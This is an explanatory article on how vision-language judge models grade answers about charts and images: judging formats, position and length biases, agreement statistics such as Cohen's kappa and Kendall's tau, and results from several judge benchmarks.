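# How vision-language models disagree when they judge answers about charts and images

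## How a model judges answers about an image, and how disagreement is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and writes text in reply. Developers compare such models by asking each one the same questions about photographs, diagrams or charts and grading the answers. A judge model is a vision-language model that does this grading. It receives an image, a question and one or more candidate answers from other models, and returns a verdict, usually with a short written explanation called the rationale. The practice comes from work on text chatbots, where *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described its main forms. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to images with an early benchmark that compared the verdicts of GPT-4V, Gemini and other models with those of people.

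Two judge models often grade the same answers differently. Sometimes the difference affects only the grades of individual answers, and sometimes it also changes which of the graded models ranks higher. Researchers use separate statistics for the two cases.

### Why developers use judge models

Human graders remain the standard of comparison, but Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". A developer who changes a model every few days cannot hire new graders each time. A judge model can regrade the whole test set and provide rationales for the developer to inspect.

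A fixed scoring rule is cheaper still, and may be enough for short answers. The traditional rule for ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions, accepts text that matches exactly or a number within 5% of the right one. *ChartM$^3$* (2025) points out that this rule rejects "5 meters" when the reference answer is "5", and accepts every year from 1900 to 2100 when the right answer is the year 2000. A programmer can fix errors like these (one version of the score in *ChartM$^3$* strips the units), but such fixes don't enable the rule to grade three sentences about a trend. According to Zheng and colleagues, scores that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do no better on open-ended questions.

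### What the judge receives and returns

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, give a typical instruction for a judge of images. The judge receives the image, the question and two answers marked A and B, and must decide which answer is better on four criteria: whether it is correct, given the image and the question; how complete and detailed it is; whether it is clear and to the point; and whether it avoids invented or unsupported claims. The judge then returns the winner, followed by a brief reason. This is a pairwise comparison that does not allow a tie. Chen and colleagues do allow one, and they ask the more capable judges to write their analysis before the verdict. Because these models generate text in sequence, a reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict, unless the model also reasoned before it began its reply.

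In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it on a scale, often from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes the levels. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses both pointwise and pairwise prompts, with different criteria. The pointwise criteria are whether the answer follows the visual information in the image and avoids unsupported assumptions. The pairwise criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A judge following the pairwise prompt can therefore reward an answer for its detail, which is not one of the pointwise criteria.

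Pairwise comparison of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so ten models need 45 and twenty need 190, while pointwise scoring needs only ten or twenty scores. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. For example, if a stricter judge gives every answer exactly one point less than another judge does, the two never give the same score, even though they rank the answers in the same order.

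Either format can include a reference answer, a known correct answer for the judge to compare against. In a prompt from *ChartAgent* (2025), the judge compares a model's prediction with the correct answer and replies "True" or "False", with a 5% tolerance for numbers. This mostly involves comparing two pieces of text. Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own reading of the chart, which can be wrong.

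### One question, two defensible verdicts

Suppose a bar chart shows yearly sales of electric bicycles in a city. The bars carry no printed values, so a reader has to estimate their heights from the gridlines. The true values, in thousands, are these:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 31 | 38 | 36 | 44 |

The question is "How did sales change between 2020 and 2022?" Two models answer:

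- Answer A: "Sales roughly doubled, from about 18,000 to about 38,000."
- Answer B: "Sales rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to about 31,000 in 2021 and 38,000 in 2022, with the larger jump in the first year, and they kept growing in 2023."

One judge picks A because both answers get the period right but only B makes a false claim about 2023, when the chart shows that sales fell slightly. Another judge picks B because the question is about how sales changed and B describes their path, while its mistake is about a year the question didn't cover. The criteria of Laskar and colleagues include both correctness and completeness but do not rank them, so neither judge has broken the instructions. With pointwise scoring, the first judge might give A a 5 and B a 3, and the second might give A a 4 and B a 5.

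A third judge might pick B for a worse reason. The bars for 2022 and 2023 are close in height, and a judge that mistakes the 2023 bar for the taller one will find no error in B. Its verdict will be the same as the second judge's. Its rationale may reveal the difference, but the rationale is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Visual grounding is the extent to which a verdict depends on what the image shows, and a verdict of "B" alone is not evidence of strong or weak grounding.

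### Biases that move a verdict

Position bias is a tendency for the verdict to depend on which answer comes first. To test for it, researchers show the judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) defines two measures from this test. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The second measure is the distance between one half and the share of all verdicts that go to the first position. This second measure can be zero even when the flip rate is not. For example, if a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 15% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 15%, its flip rate is 30%, but the two tendencies cancel and the second measure is zero.

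Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies for position bias. The more cautious one is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and record a tie otherwise. The other, which takes less computation, is to assign positions at random. Individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before, but over a large sample the bias no longer favours any one model.

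Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer. Norman and colleagues measure it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. But longer answers are sometimes better, and a good judge would then show a correlation too. Laskar and colleagues instead check whether the judge prefers the longer answer when it is the wrong one.

Informativeness bias is similar to length bias, but the judge favours the answer that gives more information, even when the image contradicts it. Answer B above is both longer and more informative, so a judge with either bias would choose it. A judge with self-preference tends to grade answers from its own model family higher. Two judges from different companies could both have this bias and disagree because of it.

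### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers, with no ties allowed:

| | Second judge picks A | Second judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First judge picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

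They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, or 75%. Some of that agreement would arise even if the verdicts had nothing to do with each other. The first judge picks A 60% of the time and the second 55%, so unrelated verdicts would coincide on A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and on B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 51%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges fill:

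kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the values between in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two judges choose each verdict equally often, kappa is the share of verdicts that one would have to copy from the other, drawing the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. The example nearly fits this description. If the second judge copied the first on half the pairs and tossed a fair coin on the other half, the expected counts would be exactly those in the table.

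Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the judges still split 25 times but agree on A 70 times and on B only 5 times, the agreement rate remains 75%. But chance agreement rises to 71%, because both judges now pick A most of the time. Kappa therefore drops to about 0.14. This makes an agreement rate hard to interpret without knowing the balance of verdicts, and it makes kappas hard to compare between two test sets with very different balances.

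Estimates of kappa from small samples are noisy. For the original table, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.66, and quadrupling the number of pairs would only halve its width. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing items from the data with replacement and recalculating kappa each time to see how much it varies.

### What accuracy implies about disagreement

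A judge's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the correct verdict. When no answer is objectively correct, the verdict is usually compared with a human preference instead. Two judges with the same accuracy can still disagree often, because they can make their errors on different items.

Two judges that each choose between two verdicts and are right on 80 of 100 items can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 items. They never disagree if they err on the same 20 items, and they disagree on 40 if they have no errors in common. If their errors are independent, the first is right and the second wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of items, and the reverse happens on another 16%, so they disagree on 32%.

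Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the general limits in order to compare how people and neural networks classify images. For judges with accuracies a and b that together come to at least 1, the share of items on which they disagree is:

- at least |a − b|
- at most 2 − a − b
- a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) if their errors are independent

Judges with accuracies of 90% and 70% must disagree on at least 20% of items and can disagree on up to 40%. Allowing the judges to declare a tie does not change these limits, but it can raise the disagreement rate for judges whose errors are independent, because two wrong verdicts may now differ. For the two 80% judges, the rate could rise from 32% to as much as 36%.

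Two judges whose errors are independent can still have a kappa above zero, because both usually find the right answer. If the right verdict is A for half the items, and each judge is 80% accurate both on those items and on the rest, they agree on 68% of items. The chance rate is 50%, so their kappa is 0.36.

Disagreement also sets an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy, which can be calculated without an answer key. The judges in the kappa example disagreed on 25 pairs. At least one of them was wrong on each of those pairs, so together they made at least 25 errors in 200 judgments, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%. Agreement does not show that the judges are accurate, since both may be wrong on any number of the 75 pairs where they agreed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models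 accept the same false claim, and point out that a system that looks only for disagreement will never flag it. If two judges are each 80% accurate, both may be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 20% of items, and the share is 4% if their errors are independent.

### Disagreement about the ranking

Most developers use a judge to find out which model is better, and care less about any single verdict. They combine the verdicts into a win rate or average score for each model and rank the models by it. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a study of text answers, uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength. The chance that model i beats model j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search systems, distinguishes whether a judge agrees with people on individual items from whether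 it ranks the systems in the same order as people do.

Two judges can disagree on many questions and still give a model the same number of wins, or agree on most questions and pick different winners. Suppose models X and Y are compared on 100 questions, and a first judge gives X 60 wins. A second judge disagrees with the first on 30 questions, 15 in each direction, so X still has 60 wins although the judges agree on only 70% of questions. A third judge disagrees with the first on just 12 questions, but always gives Y a win that the first judge gave X. X now loses with 48 wins, even though these two judges agree on 88% of questions. Disagreements tend to cancel out in the total unless they mostly favour one model. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) criticise testing judges only on single items because such tests ignore which system wrote each answer, and so can miss a judge's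 bias for or against a particular system.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both measure how closely two rankings match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on the models' ranks. It depends on squared differences in rank, so a model that the two judges rank far apart has a large effect. Tau is the share of model pairs that the judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. Nine models form 36 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.06.

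Tau and rho don't indicate where in the ranking two judges differ. If the judges rank five models identically except that they swap first and second place, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. Swapping fourth and fifth place gives the same figures, though only the first swap matters to someone choosing the best model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz raise this objection to tau, saying that it gives less information about progress at the top of a leaderboard, where the models are often closest together.

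## GPT-4V and Gemini judged against people, and the benchmarks that followed

Research on how closely models agree with people when judging answers about images largely starts with a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in February 2024. They drew 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets of photographs, web pages, infographics, maths problems and AI-generated pictures. ChartQA supplied 300 of the pairs. They then collected about 17,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4V (the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images), Google's Gemini Pro Vision, and LLaVA, a family of open models.

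Eleven judge models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, graded the answers in three ways. They scored single answers from 1 to 5 (pointwise scoring), compared two answers with ties allowed (pairwise comparison), and ranked several answers to the same question from best to worst without ties (batch ranking). Six of the paper's authors provided the human labels, with instructions to ignore answer length and model names. This is a small group, and its members knew what the labels were for.

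### Agreement with people, on all images and on charts

For scores, agreement is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. For pairs, it is the agreement rate. For batch ranking, the measure is a length-adjusted edit distance, based on the number of changes needed to turn one ordering into the other. Zero means the orders are the same, and swapping two neighbours in a list of four gives 0.5.

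| | GPT-4V, all images | Gemini, all images | GPT-4V, charts | Gemini, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (correlation) | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.645 | 0.343 |
| Pairs, ties included | 63.6% | 50.9% | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Pairs, ties left out | 77.3% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| Batch ranking (distance, lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.347 | 0.520 |

GPT-4V's judgments were closer to people's on charts than on the average dataset by every measure. Gemini's results on charts were mixed, and its batch rankings were clearly worse there. On chart pairs without ties, the two models' rates of agreement with people differed by 19 percentage points. If both judged the same pairs, the limits in the previous section imply that they disagreed on at least 19% of them.

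Gemini scored most answers about 4 and rarely used 1 or 2, which limits how well its scores can follow those of people who use the whole scale. GPT-4V declared ties about as often as people did, but its accuracy fell by almost 14 points when ties were included, so many of its ties must have been on different pairs from theirs.

Chen and colleagues also showed people the judges' verdicts and asked whether they agreed, which gave higher figures. On chart pairs, people accepted 79.6% of GPT-4V's verdicts and 62.0% of Gemini's, while the judges matched choices people had made themselves 65.7% and 50.0% of the time. When both verdicts on a pair are defensible, a person who would have picked A may still accept B after reading a reason for it, so the acceptance rate isn't a good estimate of how often a judge and a person would independently choose the same answer.

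Agreement with people also varied between versions of the same judge. A release labelled Gemini-1.0-Pro-latest matched people on only 43.9% of chart pairs without ties, 22 percentage points below the Gemini version in the table.

### Six runs of the same judge

A judge model can also disagree with itself. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4V and Gemini six times on the same items and counted an item as consistent if more than half of the runs gave the same verdict. The shares of consistent items were:

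| | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 67.5% | 54.7% |
| Scores | 61.1% | 5.4% |
| Batch ranking | 41.8% | 33.8% |

GPT-4V therefore had no majority verdict on about a third of pairs. Gemini almost never scored an answer consistently, and since it rarely gave a 1 or a 2, its scores must have varied mostly between 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4V ran at a temperature of 0.9, which is high for a judge, and a lower setting would probably have made it more consistent. Gemini was less consistent even at a lower temperature.

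The criterion is also lenient. It counts six runs that split four to two as consistent, though two runs picked at random from those six would disagree 8 times out of 15. The paper also reports a weighted average consistency on pairs, 0.836 for GPT-4V and 0.781 for Gemini, but this measure is hard to interpret. It can't simply be the average share of runs that gave the most common verdict, because Gemini had a majority on only 54.7% of pairs, which would limit that share to at most 0.774.

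Variation of this kind has to be known before disagreement between two judges means much. Suppose that, on some pair of answers, one judge picks A with probability p each time it runs and another judge picks A with probability q. If ties are not allowed and the runs are independent, the chances of disagreement are:

- 2p(1 − p) for two runs of the first judge
- 2q(1 − q) for two runs of the second judge
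- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one run of each

If two judges pick answer A with probabilities p and q, the rate at which they disagree with each other exceeds the average rate at which each disagrees with itself across repeated runs by exactly (p − q)². If both pick A 90% of the time, they will disagree in 18% of comparisons even though there is no difference between them. If one picks A 90% of the time and the other 60%, they disagree in 42% of comparisons. They disagree with themselves in 18% and 48% of comparisons, an average of 33%, so only 9 percentage points come from the difference between the judges. A researcher who runs each judge once sees the 42% but can't tell how much of it comes from that difference.

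The same problem affects tests of position bias. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MLLM-Bench*, found that 19.7% of GPT-4V's verdicts changed when they reversed the order of the answers. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Overall win rates were steadier than single verdicts, with a standard deviation of about one point or less when the researchers repeated the evaluation three times for three models.

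### Why MLLM-Bench found closer agreement

*MLLM-Bench*, first released in November 2023, also reports a much more optimistic result for GPT-4V, which agreed with the majority verdict of four people 88% of the time. The benchmark has 420 questions about images, and GPT-4V compares each model's answer with LLaVA-v1.5-13B's. The judge also receives one to three criteria written for each question, such as the range an estimate should fall in.

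To compare GPT-4V with people, Ge and colleagues used 84 questions and the answers of three models, which made 252 pairs. The 88% agreement is 147 matches out of 167 "valid" evaluations. The other 85 pairs were left out, presumably because GPT-4V or the human majority could not decide. Agreement on all 252 pairs would be 58% if those 85 counted as disagreements and 92% if they counted as matches. Since the 88% seems to exclude undecided pairs, the most comparable figure from Chen and colleagues is the 77.3% for pairs without ties, which leaves a difference of about 11 points to explain.

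The choice of models could explain much of it. Ge and colleagues picked a strong, a middling and a weak model from their leaderboard. According to GPT-4V, these beat LLaVA on 37%, 15% and 3% of the benchmark's questions. Across all 420 questions, leaving out ties, LLaVA won 727 comparisons against the three models and lost 229. A rule that always picked LLaVA would have matched 76% of these verdicts. If GPT-4V and the human judges both favored LLaVA that often in the human comparison, chance agreement would be about 64%, and 88% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67.

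The share of easy pairs in a test can greatly change the same judge's rate of agreement with people. For example, a judge might agree with people on 95% of pairs with a wide gap in quality and on 65% of close pairs. Its overall agreement rate would be 89% on a test where four fifths of the pairs have a wide gap, and 77% on a test where two fifths do.

The written criteria probably helped as well. Without them, agreement was 82.8%, or 154 of 186 valid evaluations. But the two figures cover different numbers of pairs, so the five-point gain may partly reflect which pairs dropped out. A text-only GPT-4 given a caption and a list of detected objects instead of the image reached 83%, which also suggests that many pairs were easy to decide. The figures for single evaluators are less certain, because the paper gives them as 77% to 87% in one table and 73% to 80% in another.

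Ge and colleagues then replaced GPT-4V with Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, and had it judge nine of the models. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Wide gaps between the models again made agreement easier. Under GPT-4V, the nine models' win rates ran from 3% to 37%, and the two judges disagreed only on the order of neighbouring models that were at most five points apart. The nine included none of the models at the top of the leaderboard.

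### Harder pairs

Later benchmarks use pairs of answers that are harder to judge. Several have "reward" in their names because they also test reward models, whose scores are used to train other models. In most of these benchmarks, one answer in each pair is known to be better, so results are reported as accuracy, and random guessing would score about 50%.

VL-RewardBench, from November 2024, has three parts, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists as general instructions, detection of invented content, and reasoning about images. The parts differ in size, so researchers report both the accuracy over all pairs and the average of the accuracies on each part, as *BaseReward* (2025) explains. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports 65.8% over all pairs for its own reward model and 70.0% for the average over parts, so that model did worse, on the whole, on the larger parts. Its average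 was the highest of any model in the comparison, including proprietary ones.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 pairs in six areas. For the maths and knowledge questions they sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that differences in style between models would not give the answer away. Experts then checked the reasoning in the correct answers, and 40% of the remaining questions dropped out because it was flawed. For short questions about images, the wrong answer was just a different option or number. The three best judges were almost level overall:

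| Accuracy (%) | Overall | Short visual questions | Maths | Coding | Correctness of long answers | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0 | 85.6 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 62.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0 | 87.2 | 68.9 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 87.2 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 74.8 |

Claude and Gemini had the same overall accuracy, but Claude was better at comparing code, including code for drawing charts, and Gemini was better at rejecting answers that guess a person's wealth or job from their appearance. Applying the limits from the previous section to each category shows that the two judges disagreed on between 4% and 56% of pairs.

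People also found some of these answers hard to judge. In pilot rounds, three annotators all agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told them to look for major errors and omissions and ignore debatable details.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. Three involve generating or editing images. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, covers answers to questions about images. Its questions are mostly spatial puzzles, comparisons of several images and searches for small details. Some candidate answers include sketches or edited images that the answering model made while working on the problem.

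The paper's headline figure of 75% to 80% is for one judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, across all four tasks. The paper compares this with over 90% for people. In the three generation tasks, the human figure is how often annotators agreed on the pairs left after the researchers removed those with too much disagreement or no clear preference. About half of the pairs were left. In the reasoning task, annotators assessed single answers instead of choosing between two, so that task has no human accuracy measured in the same way as the judges'.

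The researchers made the generation tasks harder by running nine judge models on every pair, in both orders, and discarding pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This is close to the opposite of the selection in *MLLM-Bench*. It may also have put the nine judges at a disadvantage, because it removed pairs that they had probably judged correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine, but Gemini 3 Pro was not. The reasoning task did not use this filter. In each of its pairs, the better answer had a correct result and reasoning that three annotators accepted, and the worse one had a wrong result or a right result with faulty reasoning.

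Judges varied most on the reasoning task. The table's two right-hand columns cover pairs in which one answer is text only, the other includes images, and the worse answer has a wrong result.

| Accuracy (%) | All reasoning pairs | Correct answer includes images | Correct answer is text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5 | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 88.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
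| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 76.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6 | 80.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 80.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 79.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 39.0 | 40.3 |

Nearly all of the judges strongly favoured answers with images, so an overall accuracy near 50% can be misleading. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both had scores that could suggest guessing, but Gemma regularly favoured answers with images, while Qwen showed no such preference. Accuracy was often higher for ordinary text answers. On a subset with text-only answers and a single image per question, GPT-5 reached 83.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9%.

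In the generation tasks, the best judges were up to 13 points more accurate on pairs of answers from different models than on pairs from the same model, which fits the idea that wider gaps between answers make judging easier. The pattern did not hold for reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was five points more accurate on same-model pairs, because the gap there depends more on which answer is right than on which model wrote it.

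Hu and colleagues also tested whether running each judge up to nine times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy rose by only about 1 point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for the Qwen3-VL models. A majority vote corrects an error only when the judge gives the right verdict in most runs, so the judges seem to have made most of their errors repeatedly rather than occasionally.

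In March 2026, Kumar, Feng and Tang of Haize Labs reported in *MJ1* that their judge scored 77.0% over the four tasks, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. On reasoning it scored 76.4%, three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. They trained it from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that scores 57.3% on reasoning. *RubricRM*, from August 2026, lists the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.9% on image editing, the same figure given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro.

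### Misread images and faulty reasoning

A judge can reach a wrong verdict because it misreads the image or because it draws a wrong conclusion from what it has read correctly. Neither version of Multimodal RewardBench records which kind of error occurred. Yasunaga and colleagues found that the best judges scored about 87% on short visual questions and 69% on maths. Weak reasoning may explain this gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the maths problems also require the judge to read a diagram or chart, the short questions require some reasoning, and the wrong answers in the two groups were produced in different ways.

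The labels in the second benchmark describe the candidate answers. When both answers were text only, GPT-5 was right on 80% of pairs where the worse answer had a wrong result and on 76% where only its reasoning was faulty. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 82% and 75%. A wrong result may come from miscounting the objects in a picture, so this comparison doesn't separate perception errors from reasoning errors in the answers or in the judges' verdicts.

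Changing the judge's procedure is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Chen and colleagues had judges work through the image and the instruction in three extra steps before giving a verdict. On chart pairs without ties, GPT-4V's agreement with people fell from 84.9% to 75.6%, and Gemini's from 65.8% to 51.1%. They attribute the drops to mistakes in the early steps carrying over into the verdict. That would make perception the weak point, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that the extra steps reduced invented content.

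Kumar and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to describe the images first, then list each answer's claims and check them against the description. Accuracy on 500 reasoning pairs rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a gain of fewer than ten pairs, which could easily be chance. Their finished judge gained much more, after training that rewarded verdicts for being correct and for staying the same when the answers swapped places. The benchmark score is not enough to tell whether that gain came from better reading of images, better reasoning or less position bias.

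## Thirteen open models grading the same chart answers

Most of the later benchmarks in the previous section pair a better answer with a worse one, so a judge's verdict is either right or wrong. Explanations and captions of charts rarely come with an answer key. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) instead used the verdicts of two larger models as the standard and measured how often thirteen smaller open models gave the same verdicts.

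The thirteen models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Laskar and colleagues chose small models because companies may not want to send confidential charts to an outside provider, and models of this size run on a single graphics processor. All of them were available by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models judge. The study's design is still useful because so many judges graded the same answers under the same instructions.

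### Two answering models and two reference judges

The charts come from two datasets. OpenCQA has open-ended questions about real charts that call for an explanation, with about 1,100 in its test set. VisText has two kinds of chart caption. Level 1 (L1) captions describe how a chart is built, including its type, title and axes. Level 2 and 3 (L2/L3) captions describe statistics, trends and patterns. Laskar and colleagues used 1,200 test items of each kind. Gemini-1.0-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku, commercial models from Google and Anthropic, had written all the candidate answers for an earlier study.

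The reference judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a large open model trained for judging. Together they produced about 100,000 judgments. For each judgment, the judge either compared the two candidate answers, with ties allowed, or scored one of them from 1 to 5. The instructions named one criterion, which was factual correctness, informativeness, relevance or overall quality. Half of the set-ups included a reference answer. The judge had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a script extracted the verdict.

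These are the agreement rates for pairwise comparison, averaged over the criteria and over prompts with and without a reference answer. The last column gives the share of replies in the required format, across all the datasets.

| Agreement (%) with | GPT-4o, OpenCQA | Critic-70B, OpenCQA | GPT-4o, L1 | Critic-70B, L1 | GPT-4o, L2/L3 | Critic-70B, L2/L3 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
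| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 75.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 72.0 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 83.4 | 98.9 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 67.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 77.4 | 97.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3 | 66.4 | 64.0 | 51.1 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 98.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 60.8 | 59.4 | 72.2 | 64.0 | 46.1 | 39.2 | 98.9 |
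| Phi-3.5-Vision-3.8B | 49.5 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 66.4 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 83.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 46.6 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.6 | 56.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 78.9 |
| Idefics-9B | 20.4 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 19.7 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 35.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MiniCPM-V-2.6, the thirteenth judge, matched the references on 39% to 69% of pairs. The paper's abstract reports about 80% agreement with GPT-4 for the best small judges, which is slightly high. LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best judge overall, averages 76% agreement with GPT-4o over the three sets, and only its average over both reference judges comes close to 80%.

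### Unreadable replies and different verdicts

The script counted an unreadable reply as a wrong verdict or, for scores, as an error of 5 points. Two scores between 1 and 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so the average error of 5.0 for PaliGemma and ChartGemma means that none of their replies contained a usable score.

ChartGemma and PaliGemma didn't give verdicts, so their 0% scores don't show that they preferred the wrong answers. When Laskar and colleagues asked ChartGemma which of two short programs was better, it wrote two lines of code that would print "Model A" and "Model B". PaliGemma, asked to score a caption, kept repeating one line about car registrations. In an October 2025 follow-up, *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues trained PaliGemma on examples of judging. Its agreement on VisText pairs rose from 0% to 55.9%,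 and the share of replies in the correct format rose from 0% to 77%.

Idefics-9B matched the references on about 22% of pairs, but only 35% of its replies had the correct format. If that share was similar for pairs and scores, its correctly formatted verdicts on pairs matched the references roughly 60% of the time, not far below Qwen2-VL-7B's rate.

Bad formatting explains very little of mPLUG-Owl3's low rates, since 98.9% of its replies were readable. On L2/L3 captions, mPLUG-Owl3 matched LLaVA-Critic-70B on 39.2% of pairs, while LLaVA-Critic-7B matched the 70B model on 85.1%. If the two small judges saw the same pairs, they gave different results on at least 45.9% of them. Many of mPLUG-Owl3's verdicts may have been ties where the reference judge picked a winner, but the published averages don't separate ties from opposite choices.

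Laskar and colleagues also measured error distance, the average gap between a judge's score and the reference judge's. On L2/L3 captions, five of the small judges had the same error distance from LLaVA-Critic-70B, 0.4 points, although their pairwise agreement with it ranged from 39.2% to 85.1%. This can happen when most scores are close together. If a reference judge gives nearly every caption a 4, a judge that always gives a 4 will have a small error distance without distinguishing good captions from bad ones.

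### How far the reference judges disagree

Laskar and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B agreed with each other, but the table implies that the two models disagreed on at least 16.7% of pairs for L2/L3 captions. LLaVA-Next matched LLaVA-Critic-70B on 83.4% of those pairs and GPT-4o on 66.7%, so on at least 83.4 − 66.7 = 16.7% it matched LLaVA-Critic-70B but not GPT-4o.

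The table also limits disagreement from above. LLaVA-Critic-7B matched GPT-4o on 69.0% of L2/L3 pairs and LLaVA-Critic-70B on 85.1%. These add up to 154.1%, so it must have matched both on at least 54.1% of pairs, and on those the reference judges agreed. Using whichever small judge gives the tightest limit in each case, the two reference judges disagreed on:

| | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
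| OpenCQA answers | 8.7% | 41.1% |
| VisText L1 captions | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| VisText L2/L3 captions | 16.7% | 45.9% |

These limits are calculated from the published table, not measured. They assume each small judge's two rates cover the same pairs, with the same replies and settings. The rates are averages over several criteria, so the limits apply only to the average, and the reference judges may have disagreed much more on one criterion than on another. Unreadable replies from the small judges don't invalidate the limits, because they count as mismatches with both reference judges.

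A small judge cannot match both references on a pair where they disagree, so its average agreement with the two on L2/L3 captions can be at most about 91.7%.

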